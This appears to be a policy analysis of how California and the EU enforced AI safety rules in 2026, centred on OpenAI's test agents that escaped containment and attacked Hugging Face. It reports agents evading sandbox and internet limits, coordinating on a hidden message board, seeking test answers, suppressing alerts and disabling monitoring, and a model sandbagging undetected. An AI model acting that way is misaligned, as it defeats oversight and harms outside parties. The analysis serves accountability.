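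A model reaches the second loss-of-control tier if it does the work of a human expert and can reliably escape detection, even when monitors read its written reasoning. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported that when testers told Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without being detected and could sometimes hide sabotage. That sounds close to the second tier, although "sometimes" is weaker than "reliably". To publish a tier, OpenAI would have had to say whether Astra had reached the second one.

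### What followed the complaints

After the first complaint, the Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the law but could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. By early December 2026, it had announced no investigation or penalty over either complaint. Its November lawsuit against OpenAI arose from the escaped agents. A confidential inquiry may be under way, but other developers can't learn from it unless they know about it. In the earlier Beta calculation, two public allegations without a response lower the estimated chance of enforcement only slightly, from 5% to about 4.5%.

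OpenAI's later system cards are a direct test of whether an accusation alone changes conduct, because the company could have added the tiers with little effort. It updated the Astra card twice in late September, mainly to correct health scores, revise some alignment tests and describe related products, but no tiers appear in the change log. It also does not seem to have added them in October, when it published reports on GPT-6 Sol and Luna, GPT-6.1 Terra and GPT-Rosalind-6, a model for the life sciences.

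The same is apparently true of GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) sorts the model's dangerous capabilities into the three categories of the Preparedness Framework. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the ratings as Critical for cybersecurity, High for biology and chemistry, and High for AI self-improvement. The last rating covers part of what the Governance Framework calls loss of control, so OpenAI published a partial answer. But the model was better than its predecessor at evading monitors in some tests, and the card does not appear to give a loss-of-control tier that reflects this.

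The accusation therefore does not seem to have produced the tiers within its first two months. This case involves one company and a disputed duty, and OpenAI's lawyers may have worried that adding tiers would look like admitting a violation. Still, noyb had more success when it warned website owners about their cookie banners: they fixed 42% of the violations within 30 days, although most owners left some in place. Those owners knew that regulators had already fined other companies under the same law, whereas Midas could not point to any fine under SB 53.

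After the February complaint, OpenAI adopted much stronger safeguards of the kind Midas had wanted. By September it was monitoring all use of Astra-based models that involved tools and alerting staff who could stop a task. New models had to pass alignment tests before employees could use them widely. OpenAI also paused work that didn't meet the new rules, and said the measures had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", according to Fortune (2026).

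These are substantive changes, but the complaint probably wasn't the main reason for them. OpenAI attributes them to the Hugging Face incident in July and to finding soon afterwards that Astra might reach the Critical level. It had also promised in February, before Midas complained, to improve its internal monitoring. OpenAI kept to its disputed reading of the Preparedness Framework, saying that Astra needed internal safeguards because of its "cyber capabilities and ability to act autonomously".

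### Will developers promise less?

The main objection to enforcing these frameworks is that a developer can avoid breaking promises by making fewer. Suppose a developer has a 5% chance of accidentally breaching each specific promise in a given year, independent of the others. A developer with ten promises has a 40% chance of breaching at least one, while a developer with two has a chance of about 10%. The first developer may well be safer, but it is more likely to end up in court. A company could also publish a minimal document to satisfy the law and keep its detailed commitments in a voluntary one.

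Developers have done some of this already. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* collects most of the examples below. It presents the Midas Project's own findings, so it gives one side of the OpenAI dispute.

| Developer | What happened | Date | Could SB 53 be the reason? |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | Released a coding model that exceeded its own limit on dishonesty | August 2025 | No, the bill had not yet become law |
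| Anthropic | Published a separate, thinner framework for legal compliance | Shortly before January 2026 | Yes, it wrote the document for SB 53 |
| Google | Cited an older model's safety evaluations for a much stronger update | February 2026 | Unclear |
| Anthropic | Dropped its promise to pause development if safeguards fell short | February 2026 | Probably not the main reason |
| OpenAI | Added the Governance Framework beside the Preparedness Framework | May 2026 | Yes, together with the EU's code |

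Anthropic is the clearest case of a company separating its voluntary safety policy from the framework it wrote for SB 53. Its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy used to commit the company to apply a certain safeguard or pause if a model reached a certain capability. Gallagher describes its SB 53 document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, as having risk tiers but no binding safeguards attached to them. An attorney general could presumably enforce only the SB 53 document as the company's framework.

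The dropped promise to pause fits the objection less well, because it was in Anthropic's voluntary document. The company had already addressed any fear of SB 53 by writing a separate document for the law. Its staff gave different reasons for dropping the promise. Chief scientist Jared Kaplan cited competitors that were "blazing ahead". Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the policy, said it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", although he did not think Anthropic had given in to that pressure. If he is right about the pressure, a strict promise can make a company's risk assessments less honest, and legal penalties could make that worse.

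OpenAI's split is harder to judge because the Governance Framework covers more kinds of risk than the Preparedness Framework, including manipulation and a broader range of loss-of-control risks, but its commitments are softer. The Preparedness Framework bars the release of a model rated high unless it has safeguards. Under the Governance Framework, OpenAI applies safeguards "as appropriate" and withholds a model if the remaining risk exceeds a level the company itself considers acceptable. It "may" consult outside experts. When OpenAI announced the Governance Framework, it described the document as applying the relevant parts of its approach to specific regulatory obligations.

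Google kept its promise to run new evaluations whenever an update brought "a material increase in performance", but read it narrowly. In February its updated Deep Think mode scored 84.6% on a difficult reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google first told Midas that the evaluations of Gemini 3 Pro still applied, and later said it had carried out additional ones. A week after the update, it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety report. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had already been running on the new model, which is plausible but unconfirmed.

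xAI had made the most precise promise of all. It would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on an honesty test called MASK. A week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9%, arguing that the limit did not apply to coding models. Anyone who could compare two numbers could see the problem, whereas the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex requires a close reading of two long documents. A lawyer at another developer might conclude that it is safer not to publish numbers.

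So the law has probably encouraged developers to split their commitments, but there is little evidence that it has made them weaken their voluntary ones, which competition was already weakening. In July 2024, more than a year before SB 53 passed, Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted that companies would discard such commitments once they became inconvenient. These examples also come from a period when nobody had publicly enforced the law against a developer for breaking its framework. A successful suit might make developers weaken their voluntary commitments faster.

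### Limits on the retreat

SB 53's ban on misleading statements covers what a company says about managing catastrophic risk in any document, so developers gain less from separating their voluntary policies from their legal frameworks. Anthropic could violate the law if it told the public that it was following its voluntary policy while ignoring it, even though that policy is not its legal framework. The same applies to OpenAI, which told reporters that the Preparedness Framework is the foundation of its approach. A developer can avoid this risk by saying less, but it would give up safety promises that help it win customers and recruit staff.

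The good-faith exception limits this protection. OpenAI disclosed its reading of the disputed rule in the report announcing the release of GPT-5.3-Codex, so a prosecutor would struggle to show that the company misled anyone. The February complaint would be stronger as a claim that OpenAI failed to follow its framework, because good faith is not a defense to that claim.

The 30-day rule also discourages developers from quietly dropping promises. A developer that removes a promise from its legal framework has to publish the new version and a justification, which journalists and employees can question. But the rule doesn't help if the framework promised little from the start, and it doesn't cover voluntary policies.

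Legislators could address thin safety frameworks by requiring minimum content. SB 53 lists ten subjects that a framework must cover, but it specifies little about what developers must write on each. A rule requiring developers to assign every new model a tier for each catastrophic risk, and to publish their reasons, would have settled the issue in the September complaint in advance. It would also have made a vague framework less useful as a legal defense.

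It is hard to decide what the tiers should measure. OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (June 2026) calls for a federal framework that would build on the state laws. According to a commentary published by the Institute for Security and Technology, several of the blueprint's central requirements depend on methods nobody has developed yet, including metrics for loss of control. Dean Ball, a policy analyst who has since joined OpenAI, has argued that the technology changes too fast for legislators to define the best standards, and that SB 53's flexibility is arguably a strength. Gallagher agrees that legislators shouldn't write technical standards but doesn't think the companies should either. In American accounting, an independent expert board writes the rules and a federal agency oversees the board, and AI could have a similar arrangement.

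Stricter laws may also be hard to pass. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of state bills, finds that the most demanding proposals failed while modest ones that matched industry practice became law. But California may not need a new statute to ask more of developers. Ziosi and colleagues list the level of detail in safety frameworks among the choices the state still has to make as it implements SB 53.

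## California's lawsuit over OpenAI's escaped agents

On November 16, 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI under two laws that are older and broader than SB 53, which the suit apparently doesn't use. The suit concerns experimental AI agents that left their test environment in July and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. The eight states that sued in October also mentioned rogue agents, but California's suit appears to be the first by a state over this incident, according to a BBC report cited in Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026).

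### The attack and the investigation

In July OpenAI was testing how well several research models could break into software. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company had meant the agents to work separately and without internet access. The agents got around both restrictions, left each other notes on an improvised message board, and searched online for answers to the test, which led them to Hugging Face. California alleges that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face over roughly two and a half days, according to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026). Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that Hugging Face said the intruders had accessed five customer datasets. The agents gained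 nothing from the attack. Most already had the right answer but wrongly believed that the test would also check how they had found it.

OpenAI missed several warnings. In late May, one of its teams noticed some forbidden internet access and an agent using the message board. In early July, the agents' activity crashed a shared internal system. Security staff rebuilt it, which happened to erase the message board, and the tests resumed. The leaders handling the crash did not know about the message board or understand what the agents' communication meant, and the agents soon set up another board.

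California and OpenAI describe the discovery differently. The state alleges that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. But OpenAI (2026) said in its first disclosure that its security team had found the activity internally. In August, it added that an alert on July 19 started the investigation, which connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day. On either account, Hugging Face noticed first, since it had already stopped the attack on its systems and announced it publicly on July 16.

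OpenAI disclosed its role on July 21. On August 26, it published a full technical report, and METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that study AI risk, published an independent one. Bonta announced a formal investigation in September and served a subpoena, a binding demand for information, on September 30, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued OpenAI 47 days later.

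The case has hardly begun, and no court has ruled on any of the allegations. The latest public development appears to be Bonta's November 22 newsletter, in which he accused OpenAI of having "disregarded red flags", according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026).

### Why SB 53 did not require a report

The state's view in September was that the attack fell below SB 53's reporting threshold, as Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports. The law requires frontier developers to report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. It recognizes four kinds:

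- tampering with or theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) that causes death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk
- a loss of control that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The definition probably explains the state's view. Nobody was hurt, and the damage fell far short of the 50 casualties or $1 billion that make a risk catastrophic. The attack came closer to the last kind of incident, because the agents got around OpenAI's controls during a test that OpenAI had designed to measure hacking skill, not to provoke an escape. But the state would also have had to find that the agents deceived OpenAI and that the episode showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. OpenAI itself called the attack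 a "warning shot" for the world, which would have helped the state argue that the risk was higher.

Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, thinks Governor Newsom should not have vetoed his broader bill in 2024. Under current law, a developer can be sued over a loss of control that isn't serious enough to require a report.

### What California must prove

The caption of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites only the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, and news reports describe the same two grounds. SB 53 could still be relevant, because the Unfair Competition Law forbids any "unlawful" business practice, which lets the state use it to penalize a breach of another statute.

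According to Headwaters Wire, California claims that OpenAI failed to put in place the continuous monitoring its Preparedness Framework called for. That failure could also violate SB 53, though the Midas Project's complaints showed how unclear it is which of OpenAI's documents counts. Bonta may have preferred the older laws because they let a judge order a company to change how it works, while SB 53 provides only a capped penalty.

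The Unfair Competition Law also covers "fraudulent" and "unfair" practices. To prove a fraudulent practice, the state has to show that OpenAI's statements were likely to deceive the public. It doesn't have to prove that OpenAI intended to deceive anyone or that a particular customer relied on the statements. Unfairness is harder to predict because California courts have used several tests, including one that weighs a practice's harm against its benefits.

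The deception claim rests on OpenAI's assurances that it monitored its models closely and tested them in secure environments. OpenAI has since acknowledged that it did not run monitors on the July tests to read the models' written reasoning, as it did elsewhere. OpenAI could reply that it never claimed to monitor everything, and that it admitted in its February report on GPT-5.3-Codex that monitoring of internal use did not operate in real time. That admission would help OpenAI answer the deception claim, but it would also help California show that the company knew about the gap.

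A public nuisance is a substantial and unreasonable interference with a right shared by a whole community or a considerable number of people. Liability can depend on what the defendant knew. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a California appeals court held former makers of lead paint responsible for making older homes safe because they had promoted the paint for indoor use while knowing it was dangerous. Bonta similarly alleges that OpenAI knew the models it was testing were dangerous and should have known the test environment was flawed, so the attack was "entirely foreseeable".

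OpenAI has at least two good replies to the nuisance claim. The first is that the attack mainly harmed one company, whereas lead affected thousands of homes. California answers that any product connected to the internet could be at risk next time. The second is that courts abate nuisances that persist, and OpenAI can argue that it has already fixed the problem. The state points to other attacks by OpenAI's agents that came to light after July. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) says Bonta also noted OpenAI's October report of internal agents that could suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

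California is asking the court for orders to stop the unlawful practices, remove the danger, surrender any profits from the practices, and pay restitution. It also seeks $2,500 from each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, for each violation of the Unfair Competition Law. The total depends almost entirely on how the court counts violations. If it counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation, the penalties would come to $400,000, less than half of SB 53's maximum for a single violation. But courts can also count misleading statements by how many people received them. In 2022, a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh, at $1,250 for each of more than 240,000 violations.

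Even so, the court's orders could matter more than the money. A judge could require OpenAI to change its safety practices by continuously monitoring every risky test and having outsiders check that monitoring. If the judge only required more accurate public statements, the order could lead OpenAI to promise less.

### The 80 incidents and the charge of stonewalling

California alleges that OpenAI recently admitted to the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI had made only 27 of these incidents public, according to Xinhua. Some headlines say OpenAI hid all 80, which is wrong if Xinhua's figure is right.

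The total is a poor measure of the danger. It may count break-ins at other companies together with minor escapes that nobody outside OpenAI would have noticed. The number of test runs is not public, so readers can't calculate a rate to compare with other developers. A company that monitored more closely would also find more incidents.

The state blames OpenAI for some of this uncertainty. It accuses the company of losing control of its agents and also of refusing to give details of all the incidents it knows about. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the state's complaint that OpenAI answered the subpoenas with "self-serving blog posts", public information and a few dozen redacted messages. OpenAI's spokesperson said the company had engaged constructively with the Attorney General's office and would continue to do so.

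Outsiders can't easily check either account. Six and a half weeks is a short time to collect and review the records of dozens of technical incidents, and some of those records probably contain hacking methods that nobody should publish. But OpenAI had already spent a month investigating the main attack with outside experts, and could presumably have given the state more than its blog posts. Bonta could have asked a judge to enforce the subpoena, but a lawsuit can also get him many of the same records through discovery, the exchange of evidence before a trial.

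More broadly, OpenAI argues that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. Other labs do appear to have the problem. Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 cybersecurity test runs and disclosed three escapes, all during tests run with an outside partner whose environment was misconfigured, according to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) in the Beijing business newspaper 北京商报. Its models reached real outside systems, and the two affected companies did not notice until Anthropic told them.

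This is a weak legal defense, since a factory can't excuse its pollution by pointing to other polluters, though a court might consider common industry practice when it decides whether OpenAI acted unreasonably. The point matters more for deterrence, because if California sues only the company whose agents drew the most publicity, rivals may conclude that they can avoid a suit by keeping incidents out of the news.

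Four days earlier, on November 12, advocacy groups sued five developers at once under the same Unfair Competition Law, asking a court to restrain work that could lead to a loss of control. Unlike the Attorney General, these groups can't collect civil penalties and can sue only if they have lost money or property, which may be hard to show for a danger that lies mostly in the future.

### What other developers can infer

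Even if California eventually loses, lawyers at rival developers now know that tests inside a company can lead to a lawsuit. OpenAI never intended to release the model mainly responsible for the attack, so a developer can't assume that its legal risk begins when a product goes on sale. The filing should raise the estimate of p for careless testing, but it reveals much less about whether California will enforce SB 53's duties to publish documents.

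Developers also know that the state will use their own words against them. Bonta cites OpenAI's assurances as evidence of deception. He cites its warnings about AI-powered cyberattacks, which go back nearly a decade, as evidence that it understood the risk. He also cites a November research report in which OpenAI found that more capable models are harder to supervise.

OpenAI's published investigation may be even more useful to the state. The company found that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. It also found that the instructions and software around its public products could make attacks on computer systems over 100 times less likely. Both findings suggest that OpenAI could have prevented the attack with methods it mostly already had. California's evidence rules generally stop a plaintiff from using later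 safety improvements to prove that a defendant was at fault, but it is much less clear that they protect a company that publishes a frank explanation of the problem.

California cites OpenAI's limited answers as a reason to sue, which should encourage rivals to answer a subpoena fully. But the most damaging number in the complaint came from what OpenAI did tell the state. A lawyer could reasonably conclude that a partial answer is the worst choice, because it gives the state evidence without earning the company credit for openness. It is unknown whether a full answer would have earned credit, since Bonta has not yet dealt publicly with a developer that gave one.

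### Will developers disclose less?

The main worry about the suit is that it will discourage developers from reporting incidents. "Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior" (1994), by the economists Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell, shows that an authority can encourage reports without weakening deterrence by letting companies that report themselves pay slightly less than the penalty they would expect if they stayed silent.

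Suppose an incident carries a $1 million penalty and a developer that hides it has a 10% chance of being caught. The expected penalty for staying silent is $100,000. If the state reduces the penalty to $99,000 for developers that report, a developer that considers only the penalties will report, and it will have almost the same incentive as before to prevent the incident. The state also saves the cost of finding the incident. But if the state charges the full $1 million even when a developer reports, that developer will report only when it is certain to be caught.

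By this reasoning, suing over the Hugging Face attack does little to discourage disclosure. Hugging Face had noticed the attack, announced it and begun investigating before OpenAI came forward. OpenAI was likely to be caught, so staying silent would have been a poor option however the state treated companies that report. But if an agent escapes for ten minutes and harms nobody outside the company, the chance that anyone finds out may be close to zero. In Kaplow and Shavell's model, the company will then report the incident only if the penalty for reporting is also close to zero.

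Even with no penalty, developers might not report an escape, because the report itself can cause bad publicity, the loss called R in the deterrence model. SB 53 reduces that loss by keeping incident reports confidential, but it does not reduce penalties for developers that report, and most escapes apparently fall below its threshold anyway.

Kaplow and Shavell assumed that violators know what they have done. Alexander Pfaff and Chris Sanchirico dropped that assumption in "Environmental Self-Auditing" (2000), a study of companies that have to search for their own violations. A company may prefer not to search if an authority can use the results against it, and then it can't fix violations it hasn't found. When the authority can observe the search, Pfaff and Sanchirico prefer to make the fine depend on how hard the company looked.

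AI developers face the same choice. Anthropic found its three escapes by reviewing records of 141,000 runs, and without that review it would have had nothing to disclose. A developer that never records its agents' actions has little to hand over under a subpoena. An authority could counter this incentive by treating unmonitored tests as worse than incidents that a developer's own monitors catch. It could also ask what share of risky tests a developer monitors, to check how hard the developer looks.

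California's suit partly follows this approach. It mainly alleges that OpenAI failed to watch dangerous tests, and a developer can avoid that accusation by monitoring more. But the suit's use of the 80 incidents discourages monitoring, because a developer that monitors more will also find more incidents. Bonta could reduce this disincentive by seeking penalties for the missing monitoring and the misleading assurances, but not for minor incidents that OpenAI itself found.

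The EPA has had a formal policy on this problem since 1995. Under its audit policy, a company that finds a violation through systematic checks, reports it within 21 days and corrects it promptly does not pay the punitive part of the fine. A company that finds the violation some other way can still have that part reduced by 75%. In both cases, the EPA can recover whatever the company saved by breaking the law. The policy excludes repeat violations, violations that caused serious actual harm, and those that an authority or an outsider found first. A similar policy for AI would exclude the Hugging Face attack, if only because the victim found it first, but could cover many of the smaller escapes.

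The policy's record is only moderately encouraging. In "Big Field, Small Potatoes" (2004), Pfaff and Sanchirico compared the violations that companies reported under it with those the EPA found through ordinary enforcement. The reported violations were typically minor, and more of them concerned paperwork than emissions. A leniency policy for AI might likewise bring in many reports of harmless escapes but few of the incidents that matter most.

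"Coerced Confessions" (2008), by Jodi Short and Michael Toffel, is more hopeful. It found that facilities were more likely to report themselves under the audit policy if they had recently faced enforcement, or if they had legal immunity for the violations they disclosed. The study did not assign enforcement at random, so some facilities may have come forward because they had more to confess. Still, its results are hard to reconcile with the idea that enforcement simply silences companies. They suggest that an authority gets the most reports by combining a threat and a reward that companies believe. California has made the threat, but it does not appear to have offered developers any reward.

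AI developers do not face routine inspections, so they have less reason than those facilities to fear that someone else will find an incident, although outsiders sometimes do. Transluce, a group that evaluates AI systems, reported that agents that seemed to come from OpenAI had tried and failed to break into a Department of Education website. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that OpenAI had not confirmed this.

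It is too early to tell how the suit has affected disclosure. The subpoena evidently did not stop OpenAI from publishing its October report on agents disabling monitoring and its November research on supervision while the state was investigating it. California then quoted both in the complaint, so what OpenAI and its rivals publish next will be better evidence of the suit's effect. If developers report fewer incidents while outside researchers keep finding as many as before, concealment would be the more likely explanation.

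### What developers changed, and why

Most of the changes since July came before the lawsuit, so it can't have caused them.

| Date in 2026 | Developer | Change | Reason the developer gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| July and August | OpenAI | Paused one stage of training on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold | The Hugging Face attack and early signs of Astra's hacking ability |
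| August 7 | OpenAI | Paused work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules | It could not rule out that Astra was "Critical" for cybersecurity |
| By late September | Anthropic | Moved about 150 engineers to security and reliability and paused non-essential training | The three escapes it had found |
| September 25 | OpenAI | Paused training of its latest models again | A new escape on September 20 and the need for more safeguards |
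| September 28 | OpenAI | Held back the release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model's unauthorized behavior |
| November 30 | Anthropic | Delayed training its next model by at least six weeks | To improve security and alignment |

The August changes were much more demanding than OpenAI would have needed just to look compliant. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes automated monitoring of all training and tests in which models at or above the level of GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. The company estimated that this monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. Staff are expected to stop the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert of the most serious kind is false.

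Not all of this was a response to the attack. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) explains that Astra had no part in it. Astra's test results might have led OpenAI to restrict work on the model even if no agent had escaped.

The new monitoring had an early test on September 20, when an agent got around its internet restrictions during training and reached an outside chatbot. An alert went off within 15 minutes and human reviewers received it three minutes later, according to 北京商报. In the earlier case, almost two months passed between the first signs and an effective response. The difference suggests that detection has improved, though the September escape was simpler and less serious. The incident also shows that agents could still escape under the new controls.

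OpenAI announced the second pause five days later, the same day it disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal websites over the summer. It promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". California says the pause ended on October 1, after six days. That may have been enough time to fix a specific weakness, but it was very little time to establish that the models themselves had become more trustworthy.

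OpenAI's delay of GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest example of a developer giving up revenue, at least temporarily. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that the model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, which OpenAI had to weigh against unauthorized behavior. OpenAI had also identified persistence as one of the causes of the July attack, which makes this explanation more believable.

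The state's investigation, which Bonta announced in September, could have added some pressure that month, but he served the subpoena two days after OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's lawyers could also have foreseen legal trouble as early as July, so fear of liability may have contributed to changes that the company attributes only to safety. Members of Congress, other states and OpenAI's own researchers were pressing the company at the same time, and nobody outside it can separate these influences.

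Only two changes came on or after November 16, the day of the filing. That day, OpenAI announced that four outside evaluators would monitor its systems during testing before release (Mills, 2026, *California Sues OpenAI Over 81 Hidden AI Agent Incidents*). The company can't have arranged this in a day, but it had known about the investigation for at least six weeks and may have chosen the date of the announcement. If the evaluators can see internal tests as well as finished products, they could catch the kind of failure that led to the suit.

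The other change is Anthropic's delay, which its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2" two weeks after the suit. The timing alone is poor evidence that the lawsuit made a difference, because Amodei had been calling for a slowdown since at least September. He also said that no incident had prompted the delay. Still, a suit against a rival could have made the decision easier, and outsiders would see much the same thing if it had deterred Anthropic.

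## The European Union's first information requests under the AI Act

The European Commission has moved more quietly than California. On August 2, 2026, it gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Later that month its AI Office, which enforces them, sent formal questions to dozens of companies. By early December the Commission had opened no formal cases and issued no fines.

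The Commission alone enforces these rules, according to the law firm Orrick (2024). A developer therefore can't change its regulator by moving its European headquarters, the way it can under the GDPR.

### Two rounds of questions

Reported dates for the first requests range from August 24 to September 1. The earliest is almost certainly right. It comes from *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers before the AI Office. By August 26, Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* had reported that the Commission had used its new powers for the first time that week.

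The Commission sent questions about copyright to more than 30 companies and questions about safety to a smaller number. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv that the safety questions went to only some developers of the "most advanced" models because the Commission had already been in close contact with several. She did not name the recipients or say how many there were.

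The safety questions covered three subjects:

- security, including how developers prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model
- outside evaluation, including how much access external testers get and what developers do with their recommendations
- monitoring of how people use a model after its release.

The copyright questions went only to developers that had not published the required summary of their training data or had ignored informal inquiries about copyright. Anyone can see whether a summary is missing, so this part of the exercise resembles the FDA's emails about missing trial results.

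In October the office sent a second round of requests, to OpenAI and Anthropic only, about the agents that had broken into Hugging Face and three other organizations. It asked both companies about every case in which a model had breached containment, whether any had affected the EU, and what the companies had since changed in their risk assessments and safety practices. A panel of independent experts, which had held a special meeting on October 9, contributed questions, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. News reports often merge this round with the first. Faisal (2026), in *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic*, dates the second round to October 14, but that is the day Virkkunen mentioned the office's requests in a speech in Dublin.

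Both companies had already volunteered documents. The AI Office found them insufficient, according to a Euronews report summarized in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). The office has not publicly explained why, but its questions suggest that it wanted broader information. OpenAI's published report described the Hugging Face attack in detail, while the office wanted a complete list of escapes and their effects in Europe. California later made an allegation about undisclosed escapes, so requesting the full list was probably worthwhile.

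### From a letter to a fine

The AI Act gives the office a series of steps, each harder on the developer than a conversation.

| Step | Article | What it involves | Used by early December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured dialogue | 91 | Optional talks before a formal request | Informal talks since at least July |
| Request for information | 91 | Documents the act requires, or other information needed to assess compliance | Yes, in August and October |
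| Renewed request | 91, 101 | A further demand, with a fine for not answering | No reported case |
| Evaluation | 92 | Access to the model so that the office or its experts can test it | No reported case |
| Measures | 93 | Changes to comply or reduce risk; restriction, withdrawal or recall of the model | No reported case |
| Fine | 101 | Payment after preliminary findings and a chance to respond | No |

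The office does not have to take every step in order. It can evaluate a model when a developer's answers are not enough to judge compliance, or when it wants to investigate a systemic risk, roughly a danger large enough to affect the whole EU market. The renewed request is more a courtesy than a limit on the office's power. Article 101 simply penalizes failure to comply with a request, although Euractiv says a silent company risks a fine after the renewed one.

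A company that gives a false or incomplete answer to an information request can be fined as much as one that breaks the act's safety rules, up to €300 million if its turnover is €10 billion.

This matters for small escapes that a developer could otherwise keep to itself. Before October, hiding one mostly meant not publishing it. Now, leaving it out of an answer to the AI Office is a separate offense. Discovery may still be unlikely, but the office has also opened a channel for whistleblowers, and a developer's engineers usually know when an agent has escaped. A developer that kept no records can still truthfully answer that it knows of no escapes, though the office might count the lack of records as a failure to manage risk.

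The EU's code of practice is voluntary, but a developer that signs and follows it can use it as evidence that it meets the act's duties. A developer that doesn't sign must demonstrate compliance another way and, according to the Commission's 2025 guidelines, may receive more information requests and more demands for access to its models. Signatories can still be fined. The Commission must take code commitments into account when it sets a fine, but the article on fines doesn't specify whether they make it smaller or larger. A developer that kept most of its commitments could reasonably expect a reduction, but signing the code and then ignoring it might make a developer's position worse.

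### Does the act cover models still in testing?

The escapes at OpenAI and Anthropic happened during tests, and lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act applies to tests. The answer also matters to Google, which disclosed in September that a Gemini model had entered three companies' systems during a cybersecurity test (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*).

The companies' best argument is Article 2(8), which excludes from the act any research, testing and development that takes place before a model goes on the market. OpenAI never intended to release the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack. On a plain reading, the act therefore does not cover how OpenAI tested it.

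Commission officials take what Faisal calls an effect-based view, in which the exemption ends once an escaped agent affects people outside the laboratory, such as Hugging Face's users in the EU. Faisal's article is a secondary account, but it is consistent with a Bloomberg report. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarizes that report, in which people familiar with the matter said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

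The act's text gives the Commission some support. Article 2(8) does not exempt testing in real-world conditions, and an agent inside another company's servers is certainly outside the laboratory. However, the act defines such testing as a trial of a system for its intended purpose, which does not describe an accident well. Article 55 helps the Commission more, because it requires developers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce risks from a model's *development*, as well as from its sale and use. Including development would serve little purpose if the act ignored everything before release. The companies can answer that Article 55 binds only a "provider", someone who puts a model on the market, and that a model that is never released has no provider.

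According to Faisal, Anthropic's escapes involved Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an unreleased model. The exemption applies only before release, so it would not cover a test of either named model if that model was already on the EU market at the time. Anthropic could then have a weaker legal defense than OpenAI, even though OpenAI's incident was much larger.

An effect-based rule also has the odd consequence that if two developers ran the same careless test, only the one whose agent found a way out would have broken the law. But the opposite reading leaves a bigger gap, since developers increasingly keep their most capable models for internal use. Euractiv reported that OpenAI notified the EU of the Hugging Face attack under the AI Act. A cautious lawyer would notify the EU even if the duty were doubtful, so the notification doesn't show that OpenAI thought it had to.

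The dispute over Article 2(8) makes the information requests more important. The Commission would have to win that dispute to fine a company for a careless test. It might not have to win it to fine a company for a misleading answer, although the company could object that the Commission had no right to ask about exempt activity. Only the EU's courts can settle this, and they are unlikely to do so soon.

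### Persuasion and the threat behind it

The AI Office's approach closely follows the theory of enforcement in *Responsive Regulation* (1992), by Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite. The book describes a pyramid of responses. The regulator starts with persuasion at the wide base, where most cases should end. If a company refuses to cooperate, the regulator moves up to warnings, then to fines, and finally to suspending or revoking the company's license. If the company starts to cooperate, the regulator moves back down.

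Ayres and Braithwaite argued for starting at the bottom of the pyramid because persuasion costs little and because punishing a company that was already trying to comply can make it resentful and legalistic. The approach still depends on companies believing that the regulator will escalate if necessary, since a company that doubts this has no reason to settle at the lower levels.

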